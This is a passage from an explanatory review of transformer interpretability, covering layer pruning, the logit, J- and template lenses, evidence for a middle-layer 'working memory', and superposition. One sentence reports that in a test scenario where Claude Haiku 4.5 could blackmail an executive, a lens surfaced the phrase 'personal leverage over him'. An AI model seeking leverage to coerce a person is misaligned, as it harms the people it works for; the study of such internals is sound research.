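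A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a state extends 10 units along a direction for bigness and 0 along a direction that separates English from Chinese. Let the row for the Chinese token be (1, −0.5) and the row for the English token be (1.15, 0.575), which is its mirror image but 15 percent longer. The logits are then 10 for Chinese and 11.5 for English, which makes the English token about 4.5 times as likely, even though the state is 0 along the language direction. Wendler and colleagues measured an average row length of 1.52 in Llama-2-70B, with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a difference of 15 percent is realistic.

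The swap is also harder to interpret if "big" and 大 have similar directions, because exchanging "big" for "long" then moves the state partway from 大 to 长. The experiment shows that the model uses something close to the English direction, but a swap along the Chinese direction might have worked too. When Nanda's team repeated the multilingual tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, they read and swapped the Chinese token as a baseline. They judged that both the reading and the intervention replicated. On balance, Nanda still thinks that the Claude models represent things in English by default, but suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of English and Chinese.

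### Rules that carry over between vocabularies

A division of labour should also appear when the surface form varies by word choice within one language. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, wrote short sequences that follow rules such as ABBA, using two sets of words with no overlap. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA. They trained a probe to identify the rule on sequences from one set and tested it on the other. The probe received only the vector that a layer adds, so its success reflects what that layer contributes, not what earlier layers passed on.

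In Qwen3-8B, the probe transferred best in the middle layers. A second probe, trained to name a visible token, became less accurate at similar depths. The middle layers therefore seem to add information about the pattern that does not depend on the words used.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether these layers matter for later computation. They skipped one layer $s$ at a time and measured how much the vector added by each later layer $l$ changed:

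$$D(s,l) = \frac{\|\Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l\|}{\|\Delta_l\|}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds, and $\bar\Delta_l$ is what it adds after the skip. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Lad and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A later layer can add a quite different vector while the top prediction on ordinary text stays the same.

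For a finer test, they ranked attention heads by how much information pairs of heads carried jointly that neither carried alone, as opposed to information that both shared. The highest-ranked heads were mostly in the middle layers. Removing heads from the top of the ranking down reduced the reasoning accuracy of Gemma 3 12B the most, removing them at random reduced it less, and removing them from the bottom up reduced it least. The ranking used only ten mathematics questions and represented each head's output vector at each step by a single number, its length. It may be good enough to find important heads, but it gives little information about what they compute.

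Zhang and colleagues estimated that hidden states vary along fewer dimensions in the middle layers, and interpreted this as a more compact, rule-like representation. *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024) describes an earlier study by Emily Cheng and colleagues that found the opposite, a peak in dimension in the middle layers of five models. The peak was absent in untrained models and on random text. The two studies used different estimators, and Zhang and colleagues looked only at states produced while the model was writing out mathematics answers, so the type of text may explain the difference. Both studies found that surface details become harder to recover in the middle layers while more abstract properties become easier to recover, so this finding is more secure than any claim about compactness.

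### The case that many layers do little

A simpler possible explanation for the deletion results is that many layers do little. Csordás and colleagues cite a study in which Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, although its performance on mathematics got worse. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that up to 20 or 30 percent of layers can usually be removed with only a slight loss on basic measures such as how well a model predicts text.

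Csordás and colleagues based their argument on Llama 3.1 70B, where the vectors that layers added, relative to the size of the residual stream, shrank sharply around the middle and grew again only in the last few layers. Through much of the first half, layers tended to add vectors that pointed against the current state, which suggests they were erasing features. From the middle onward, they mostly strengthened existing features. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added.

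They then asked whether a deeper model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation. They fitted linear maps from the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of Qwen 2.5 14B, for every pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers. This counts against the idea that depth brings new kinds of computation, but it supports a division of labour between layers, because it suggests that a layer's role is related to its relative depth.

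Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to measure how much of a model's depth does more than refine the prediction. They defined this "effective depth" in three ways. The first is the layer where additions to the state switch from erasing it to strengthening it. The other two compare the logit lens's output with the model's final output. One is the layer where the KL divergence between them falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where their top five tokens first overlap by more than 30 percent. On GSM8K, the results as a share of all layers were as follows.

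| Qwen2.5 instruct model | Layers | Erasing to strengthening | KL divergence below half | Top-five overlap above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The first measure is fairly stable across model sizes, so larger models have more layers after the switch. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not have a consistently greater effective depth than the models they came from. How much depth a model uses depends heavily on the definition. In the 14B model, 31 percent of the layers come after the boundary under one definition and only 4 percent under another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

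They also conclude that harder tasks do not use more depth, which agrees with Csordás and colleagues. However, by the first measure, the boundary was three to five layers deeper on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, in all four instruct models. On AIME, a much harder mathematics contest, it was one to three layers shallower than on GSM8K. Depth may therefore vary with the type of task without increasing with difficulty. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out a three-step sum, the J-lens showed the intermediate results at successively later depths, which is a counterexample to the claim that later steps of a calculation do not run in later layers.

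The term "effective depth" can mislead, because the layers after the boundary still matter. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping one in the first half. A small effect from skipping a layer would not show that the layer was idle, since later layers can sometimes make up for a missing one. Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream makes such redundancy more likely by letting several paths contribute to the same output.

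### Inputs that averages hide

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. If a layer matters only for arithmetic, or for closing brackets in code, deleting it will barely change the model's average performance on web pages. But even a small average effect can ruin a long answer. Suppose deleting a layer changes 5 percent of top predictions, independently. In a solution of 100 tokens, about five will change, and the chance that none does is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent. Many changes are harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym, but a single wrong digit can make the answer wrong.

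Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, showed that which layers seem important depends heavily on how the model is tested. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in different ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score. On GSM8K, removing a single layer from Qwen3-8B could lower accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and the sensitive layers included 6, 23 and 35.

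Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found that removing one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially reduced its accuracy on simple arithmetic. They tested 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and scored only the first token of each answer, so small errors building up from token to token could not explain the drop. The same layers mattered on GSM8K, but summaries of news articles barely suffered unless the removal damaged the model's writing in general. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 23 led to many unbalanced parentheses in code. These results suggest that the division of labour is finer than four stages and differs between models, since arithmetic depended on middle layers in Llama and deeper ones in Qwen.

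Like other ablations, deleting layers can also do harm by giving later layers unfamiliar input. If that is the cause, retraining should repair most of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained the rest on answers written by the intact versions. A pruned Llama recovered about 90 percent of its original performance on classification tasks, but only 63 percent on tasks that required written answers. They then retrained every weight of the pruned models on GSM8K problems. Llama rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent accuracy and Qwen from 2.1 to 65.2, while the intact models scored 79.3 and 89.4. Retraining therefore repaired much of the damage, but the remaining gap suggests that the lost layers did work the others could not easily take over, although more training might narrow it. A separate Llama model with half its layers removed reached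 only about half of its baseline score on GSM8K, even though its developers had retrained it on about 94 billion tokens.

Longer reasoning does not compensate for the missing layers either. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* gave pruned models budgets of 512 to 8,192 tokens to reason before answering. In all but very lightly pruned models, accuracy levelled off as the budget grew. Removing selected directions in J-space, rather than whole layers, likewise impairs internal reasoning while leaving most other abilities intact.

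Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect of skipping a layer across tokens and prompts, because some late layers might be needed only rarely and an average would hide this. The second half of the layers still had little influence on later computation, which weakens the reply. But the main results came from ten mathematics problems, too few to catch a rare computation. The measure would also miss a late layer that writes a correct digit straight into the current prediction, since later layers don't have to use that digit.

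Judging by these tests, not every layer has a hidden speciality. Shrestha and colleagues could remove some early layers from Qwen and some deeper ones from Llama with minimal effect, even on mathematics and code. The pruning studies also compare results on whole benchmarks, so they support the reply only indirectly. A more direct test would delete a layer, find the tokens in ordinary text whose predictions change, and check whether predicting those tokens requires the kind of computation the layer is thought to perform.

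## The view that the middle layers hold a working memory

If one layer uses an earlier layer's result, the model has to store that result in between. Nanda argues that this alone is a reason to expect a working memory. To answer (3 + 4) × 2 without writing out steps, a model first has to compute 7, which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Layers can pass information to later layers only through the residual stream, so the 7 has to be in the stream, probably as a direction.

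The argument so far doesn't rule out that each intermediate is in a private code that only one later component can read. Nanda argues for a common format from how models recall facts. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him at the token "Jordan", such as basketball and Chicago, before it has processed any question about him. The rest of the text might require any of these facts in many different ways, and a component that uses "basketball" here would also be useful for other players. It is therefore efficient to have one direction for basketball at each layer, which many components can write to and read from. If only one component ever reads what another writes, Nanda expects that the two may not use the shared direction.

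The main evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that make a model more likely to output particular words, now or later, and tested whether the model also uses these directions for other things. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

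Suppose we change the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small vector $\delta$. The change passes through the remaining layers, and attention also carries it to later positions. At any position $t'$ from $t$ onward, the last hidden state changes by roughly

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The matrix in front of $\delta$ is the Jacobian. Each of its entries gives the rise in one number of the last state per unit increase in one number of the middle state. The Jacobian varies with the prompt and the position because the layers are nonlinear, so the J-lens uses an average:

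$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Gurnee and colleagues took the average over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. (For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, since including the last one sometimes added noise.) The lens then substitutes this matrix for all the remaining layers and finishes with the model's usual readout:

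$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the toy model whose later layers make a quarter turn, the Jacobian is that turn, so the J-lens gives "cat" where the logit lens gave "dog". In the last several layers of Sonnet 4.5, the two lenses give nearly the same results.

Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes up what the state contains with how the model uses it on that prompt. Suppose one more unit of a "Mars" feature raises the logit of "red" by 2, but only when the prompt is a question about the planet's colour. It also raises the logit of "Mars", now or later in the text, by 1 in half of all contexts, but not in the colour question. The Jacobian from the colour question alone would give "red". If one context in a hundred is the colour question, the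 average effect is 0.02 on "red" and 0.5 on "Mars", so the J-lens gives "Mars".

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues also has one matrix per layer, but it is trained to predict the output, so it picks up anything that tends to go with a given state. According to Nanda, the J-lens does better because it uses an infinitesimal increase in a concept, which later layers can't process further, so the lens shows only what is already in the state. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the colour question even an infinitesimal increase in "Mars" raises "red". The average hides that effect only because such questions are rare. If later layers made some association in most contexts, it would survive the averaging, and the J-lens would show it as though it were already in the state.

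In Nanda's example, "basketball" is an unlikely next token after "Jordan" but may well come up later, so a lens based only on the next token could miss it. How much including future tokens helps is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the lens to the present token or to future ones, and concluded that the choice made little difference. Nanda reads the same results as showing that a lens restricted to the present token is only slightly better than the logit lens, and that the rest of the full lens's advantage comes from future tokens.

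It is still surprising that output words are a good guide to what a middle layer stores. Nanda suggests that one later use of many concepts is to output the corresponding word, so a concept's direction should raise that word's score in at least some contexts. A second suggestion is that many components have to use the same direction for a concept, but it hardly matters which, so training can determine the choice. If training often pushes them slightly towards the word's output direction, and its other pushes are arbitrary and cancel out, they will end up near the output direction.

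### The J-space

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by $J_\ell$ gives one row per vocabulary token, called the token's J-lens vector. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the hidden state. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can usually reproduce any state exactly. A definition of the J-space as everything they can express would therefore take in the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues instead allow only a few vectors at a time, and no negative amounts:

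$$h_{\text{J}} = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i \geq 0, \quad |S| = k$$

Here $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token $i$ and $S$ is a set of $k$ tokens, usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all such sums. A state's J-space component is the point in the J-space closest to it, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. A search algorithm approximates the J-space component by adding one vector at a time.

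In the toy model's last layer, the J-lens vectors are the unembedding rows: (2, 0) for "cat", (0, 2) for "dog" and (1, 1) for "sat". If the state is (1, 0.5) and the decomposition may use only one vector, the closest multiple of the "cat" vector is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.5. The closest multiple of the "sat" vector is (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of 0.35, so the J-space component is 0.75 times the "sat" vector, even though "cat" has the higher logit. The lens and the decomposition can therefore give different results for the main content of a state, because only the lens gives longer vectors an advantage. With two vectors allowed, 0.25 times "cat" plus 0.5 times "sat" reproduces the state exactly. A real stream has thousands of dimensions, and 25 vectors leave most of the state unexplained.

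### Editing what the model names

If the J-space is a working memory, changing its contents should change what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues started with a simple case. They told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout, and the model answered "Soccer". They then exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the hidden states:

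$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The columns of $V$ are the two J-lens vectors. The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amount of each vector in the state, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. In the toy model, the state (1, 0.5) contains 0.5 of "cat" and 0.25 of "dog". Swapping these amounts gives (0.5, 1), which ranks "dog" above "cat". In a real model, the swap leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 answered "Rugby" after the swap.

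Some of this success is expected, because the researchers chose these vectors for their effect on output words. Stronger evidence would be that other directions representing the same concept lack this effect. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's hidden state just before it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They then repeated the naming experiment across 14 categories, scaling every change to the same size, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

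| What they swapped | New item reached the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% |

The 5 percent fell to zero when they also held the concept's J-space contents at their original values to stop later layers from putting the new concept back there.

Scaling the changes to the same size favours the J-space part. If that part has 6.5 percent of the variance, it is naturally about a quarter as long as the whole concept vector, and the rest of the vector is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. The comparison therefore measures each part's effect per unit of length, not how much it contributes in an ordinary run.

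A second experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report anything it noticed, while they added a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at the positions of the user's message. The model named the added concept in most trials. Adding only the J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well, but adding the rest of the vector led to few reports, even at several times the strength. The model did not output "lightning" until it reached the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. So a J-lens vector does more than push the model towards a word regardless of context.

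### One direction with many uses

If many components share a memory, one edit to it should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts with different questions about the same item, such as the capital, language and continent of France. For every prompt, they made the same edit in the middle layers, replacing "France" with "China". The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

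The swap shows that the answers depend on something that lies at least partly along the "France" vector, but it does not establish that the model keeps a single copy of the country for every kind of question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if the model kept a separate copy for each kind, the swap would have changed at most one answer. However, a J-lens vector is an average over many contexts, so it could be a blend of several directions with different uses, and one swap would then change them all.

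The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four questions for each. At normal strength, the swap made the answer for the new item the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent). At double strength, it did so in 101 (53 percent). Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did.

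Swaps tended to fail when the state had little of the original item's J-lens vector. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, which would limit what the working memory is for. Or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words, which would only be a fault in the lens. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of sharing in the model's weights. They fed single vectors of equal length into the feed-forward network of the next layer and measured the size of its output. Up to about a third of the model's depth, J-lens vectors had about the same effect as random vectors. Their effect was roughly ten times as large in the middle layers and fell again near the end.

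They also selected the 1 percent of middle-layer attention heads that best copied J-lens vectors from one position to another. Switching these heads off changed the top next-token prediction at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for randomly chosen heads. But the model then reported an added concept 9 percent of the time, down from 54 percent, while switching off random heads did not lower this rate.

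Butlin and colleagues, philosophers and researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious, point out that the broad influence is partly expected, because the J-lens selects directions with large effects on the output. These directions could also have large effects inside the model, each through its own route. The attention heads are harder to explain this way, because a small set of them seems to copy many J-lens vectors. Butlin and colleagues still consider this evidence inconclusive, because the reported scores are averages, and the heads may copy only some of the J-space or copy it imperfectly.

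### Three regions

The J-lens gives a readout at every layer, but Gurnee and colleagues argue that only the middle layers work as a memory. For their first piece of evidence, they measured how similar each layer's J-lens vectors are to one another, then compared the resulting patterns between layers. Rotating all the vectors in a layer would not change its pattern, so the comparison is unaffected by the changes of coordinates that cause problems for the logit lens. The layers of Sonnet 4.5 fell into three consecutive blocks, with boundaries at about 38 and 92 percent depth. Gurnee and colleagues called these the sensory, workspace and motor regions.

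Four other measures change at around the same places:

| Measure | Before about 38% | Between | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often top J-lens tokens include the model's next-token prediction | almost never | rises slowly | rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis of the scores | near zero | high | falls |
| Persistence of the top token across nearby positions | about chance | well above chance | falls towards chance |
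| Share of dimensions that the J-lens vectors occupy | small | most | rises further |

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. Here, a high value means that a few tokens stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. In the middle region, the lens picks out a few words that often stay the same from one position to the next and usually aren't the next token, which is what it should show if these layers hold a working memory.

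The boundaries are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers, so neighbouring measurements are about 4% of the model's depth apart, and they note that some models change more gradually. In the Qwen model that Nanda's team tested, the middle layers seemed to form two or three overlapping bands.

The middle region isn't uniform in Claude either. In one experiment, a sentence hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. One task was to name that country, and the other was to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector at 75 to 92 percent depth made the model less likely to output "France" in both tasks. Removing it at 38 to 54 percent depth had little effect on the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to output "France" by mistake. The early part of the region therefore seems to hold the concept for other computations to use,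 while the later part seems closer to an intention to output the word.

All the measures in the table come from the J-lens, so they could reflect a weakness of the lens in early layers. An experiment with ambiguous inputs avoids this problem, at least in part. Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names, $A$ and $B$, in varying proportions, and put the blend into sentences about, for example, a place someone wants to visit. At each layer, they measured how far the state had moved from the one for pure $B$ towards the one for pure $A$:

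$$s = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of $A$ in the blend, and the experiment uses no lens. In early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about 38 percent depth, it stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped between them at a threshold. For the most ambiguous blend, the states in early layers were about halfway between the two countries. In later layers, most were close to one country or the other, depending on the sentence.

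This shows that something changes in the model itself and not just in the lens, but the change is spread across layers. The range of blends over which the state switches narrows steeply between about 21 and 42 percent depth, so much of the change comes before the supposed boundary. The J-space component sharpens somewhat earlier than the rest of the state. A simpler explanation for the jump would be that layers correct odd inputs by pulling them towards familiar ones. A blend of two embeddings is unlike any real token, so this correction would produce the same jump without any shared memory.

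### Whether the early layers are really empty

In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly meaningless. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor guide so far from the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, provide some evidence for the second. Their R-lens changes only how the Jacobian is computed. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses, the calculation treats some quantities as constants, including the scale factor in each normalisation step. The model's run is unchanged, so any difference between the two lenses comes from the gradients. The R-lens gives clearer readouts in earlier layers and sometimes finds relevant concepts that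 the J-lens misses. Some of the apparent emptiness is therefore due to the J-lens, and a better lens might move the 38 percent boundary.

Noise is also a problem in the middle layers, where some top tokens make no sense to researchers. Nanda expects it to matter more when researchers edit a state than when they read one. Subtracting a J-lens vector removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder in the opposite direction to remove the rest also amplifies any error in the vector. The J-lens may not help with every model. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens first worked well on GPT-2, so there may have been little for the J-lens to correct.

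### How much it holds

To estimate the capacity of the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the decomposition one by one until the next improved it no more than a random direction would. In the middle region, they typically reached this point at about 25 vectors. Together, those vectors never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the hidden states beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

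Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model had read only "shark" in a list, the J-lens also gave "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". To count ideas more carefully, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked after each word which of the 80 were in the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present at any time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole list was present within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animal words mostly disappeared within a few items.

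Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the J-lens vectors of its members. Part of the effect may come from the lens. If "shark" and "whale" have similar vectors, then a state that contains only "shark" will also score highly for "whale". This problem is less likely to affect the figure of six unrelated words, but that figure could be too low because, as Butlin and colleagues note, the count leaves out any concept without its own token.

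A limited memory should also show interference between tasks. When the model had to keep two unrelated concepts in mind while copying a sentence, both appeared in the lens at the same position about as often as they would by chance. A concept and a mental calculation rarely appeared together. Where one was present, the other was too only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent in a control that measured each task in a separate prompt. Most of the interference affected the calculation, whose answer appeared near the top of the readout somewhere in 72 percent of trials, down from 95 percent when the model had only the calculation to do. So the contents do seem to compete for space, but the competition depends on what the model is doing with them, and no fixed number of slots describes it well.

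### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can only identify concepts that a single token expresses. For "blackmail", it gives "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. Adding up the vectors for a phrase's tokens doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed two extensions. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages that each end just before a chosen word, for about 12,700 words. The vector for word $w$ is

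$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average hidden state at the end of the passages for $w$, $\mu$ is the average over all words, and $\Sigma$ describes how the states vary. The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the inverse stable.

Stein's lemma connects this vector to the J-lens. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the model outputs $w$ next from state $x$. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average gradient of $g$ equals $\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$. The expectation is $\mu_w - \mu$ times the overall probability of $w$, so the template points in the direction that raises the probability of $w$ fastest on average. Real states don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so this argument is only a motivation.

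The template lens found intermediates of one to four tokens about equally well, whereas the J-lens got much worse as the intermediates got longer. But the template lens sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does, and it can find only words on its list.

The second extension, the oracle lens, doesn't need a list. One trained model turns any short phrase into a template-like vector, and another learns to propose phrases whose vectors together reconstruct the hidden state. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the lens explained 31 percent of the variance after rescaling. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, the lens produced "personal leverage over him" at the sign-off of an email. At most positions its phrases were likely continuations of the text, but at full stops and line breaks they were often comments on the situation.

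*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces Concept Lens, a method that needs less computation. It takes likely first tokens from the J-lens or the R-lens and has the model complete each one into a phrase, given the original prompt. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed text, which contains an instruction to remember the concept followed by a statement that Paris is the capital of France. The hidden states over the unrelated statement about Paris, minus their usual values, give a vector for the phrase. Finally, the method ranks phrases and single tokens together by how well they match the original hidden state.

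The researchers tested it on 2,400 prompts with a known intermediate, such as one that describes a black hole and asks for the boundary around it (the event horizon). The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the intermediate reached the top ten in at least one middle layer. For the last two columns, the researchers themselves added the correct phrase to the candidates.

| Model | Concept Lens (J-lens) | Concept Lens (R-lens) | Template lens | Concept Lens (J-lens), phrase supplied | Template lens, phrase supplied |
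|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 91.9 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 98.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 80.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 83.3 | 80.8 |

The template lens did poorly mainly because its list contained only 25.7 percent of the correct phrases, even after Gong and colleagues enlarged it to 38,400 entries. When the correct phrase was among the candidates, both the template lens and the J-lens version of Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten about 84 percent of the time. The main difficulty is therefore including the correct phrase among the candidates, rather than ranking it highly once it is there.

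Concept Lens also has a weakness that the J-lens lacks. Its candidates come from a model that has read the prompt, so a phrase can enter the list because the text implies it, whether or not the hidden state contains it. The ranking partly guards against this, since changing only the hidden state, with the candidates fixed, sharply changed which phrase ranked first. Editing the hidden states along the derived vectors moved the new concept's answer into the top ten and the old concept's answer out of it in 15.7 to 59.4 percent of trials, depending on the model and the underlying lens. Random directions did this in less than 2 percent.

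Even with longer phrases, these methods produce an unstructured list. The list could contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing which belongs to which. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well combine its concepts into relations that such a list cannot represent.

### One memory or several

Butlin and colleagues find strong support for the claim that some representations are open to report and flexible use, but they treat the claim that these form a single system as a separate one. A single system would have shared rules for what gets in, and its current contents would affect what comes next. The limited capacity, the ordered steps in mental arithmetic and the copying heads all suggest a single system. But nobody has yet explained how a concept enters the J-space, so the J-space could still be a collection of separate mechanisms that have little in common except an effect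 on future words. Nanda's efficiency argument gives a reason to expect sharing, but it doesn't require one system for everything.

The word "workspace" in the title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when a small shared channel broadcasts it to all of them. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain-based version of the theory, regard the J-space as an analogue of the brain's workspace because its contents are reportable, limited and available for many uses. But they note that the J-space has no dedicated neurons, that a transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass, and that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. They also think the all-or-nothing entry that marks conscious access in the brain has not yet been fully demonstrated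 in the J-space, although the tests with ambiguous inputs, which Gurnee and colleagues added after the commentary's first draft, provide some evidence of it. Gurnee and colleagues likewise conclude that the J-space has many of the functional properties of the brain's workspace but only some of its architectural ones, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

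## The view that the middle is a dense mixture of features

The few words that the J-lens picks out account for at most a tenth of the variance in a middle-layer state. On the fourth view, much of the rest consists of overlapping features. On this view, the middle layers are hard to read partly because measuring any one direction also picks up traces of other features, and partly because most of the features have no word of their own in the vocabulary.

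### Superposition

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. Take three features in a plane, whose directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

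To read a feature, we take the dot product of the state with the feature's direction. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. The unwanted −0.5s are called interference.

| Active features | State | Readings | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
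| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, a function called ReLU, which sets negative readings to zero, removes all the interference. When two are active, those two still stand out, but at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the state looks as if none were.

This packing works well if features are sparse, or rarely active. If each of the three features is active on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others, then only about 1 percent of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. If each were active half the time, the figure would be 57 percent. Many properties of text are rare. For example, few tokens are part of a DNA sequence or a page range in a citation.

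Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. When all the features were usually active, the networks kept only the most important ones, one per dimension. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them at overlapping angles. Networks without the ReLU never did this. To find what share of a dimension a feature gets, they divided its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, itself included:

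$$\text{share}_i = \frac{f_i \cdot f_i}{\sum_j (u_i \cdot f_j)^2}$$

Here $u_i$ is $f_i$ rescaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature's share is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the three shares add up to the plane's two dimensions. The networks also learned other regular shapes, such as pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of their setup, and were unsure how much of it would carry over to real networks.

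Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, looked for errors caused by overlapping features in real language models. In theory, a decoder can recover sparse features exactly from far fewer dimensions than there are features, but only without noise. With noise, features with similar directions are harder to separate, so a model should make more mistakes when it has to combine them. They estimated directions for individual concepts and used the angles between them to predict where models would fail. Models were more accurate when the directions were closer to perpendicular, both on questions that combine two facts and when recalling facts in different languages. This fits superposition, but it is only a correlation. Concepts with similar directions may also have similar meanings, and a model could confuse them for that reason.

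### Sparse autoencoders

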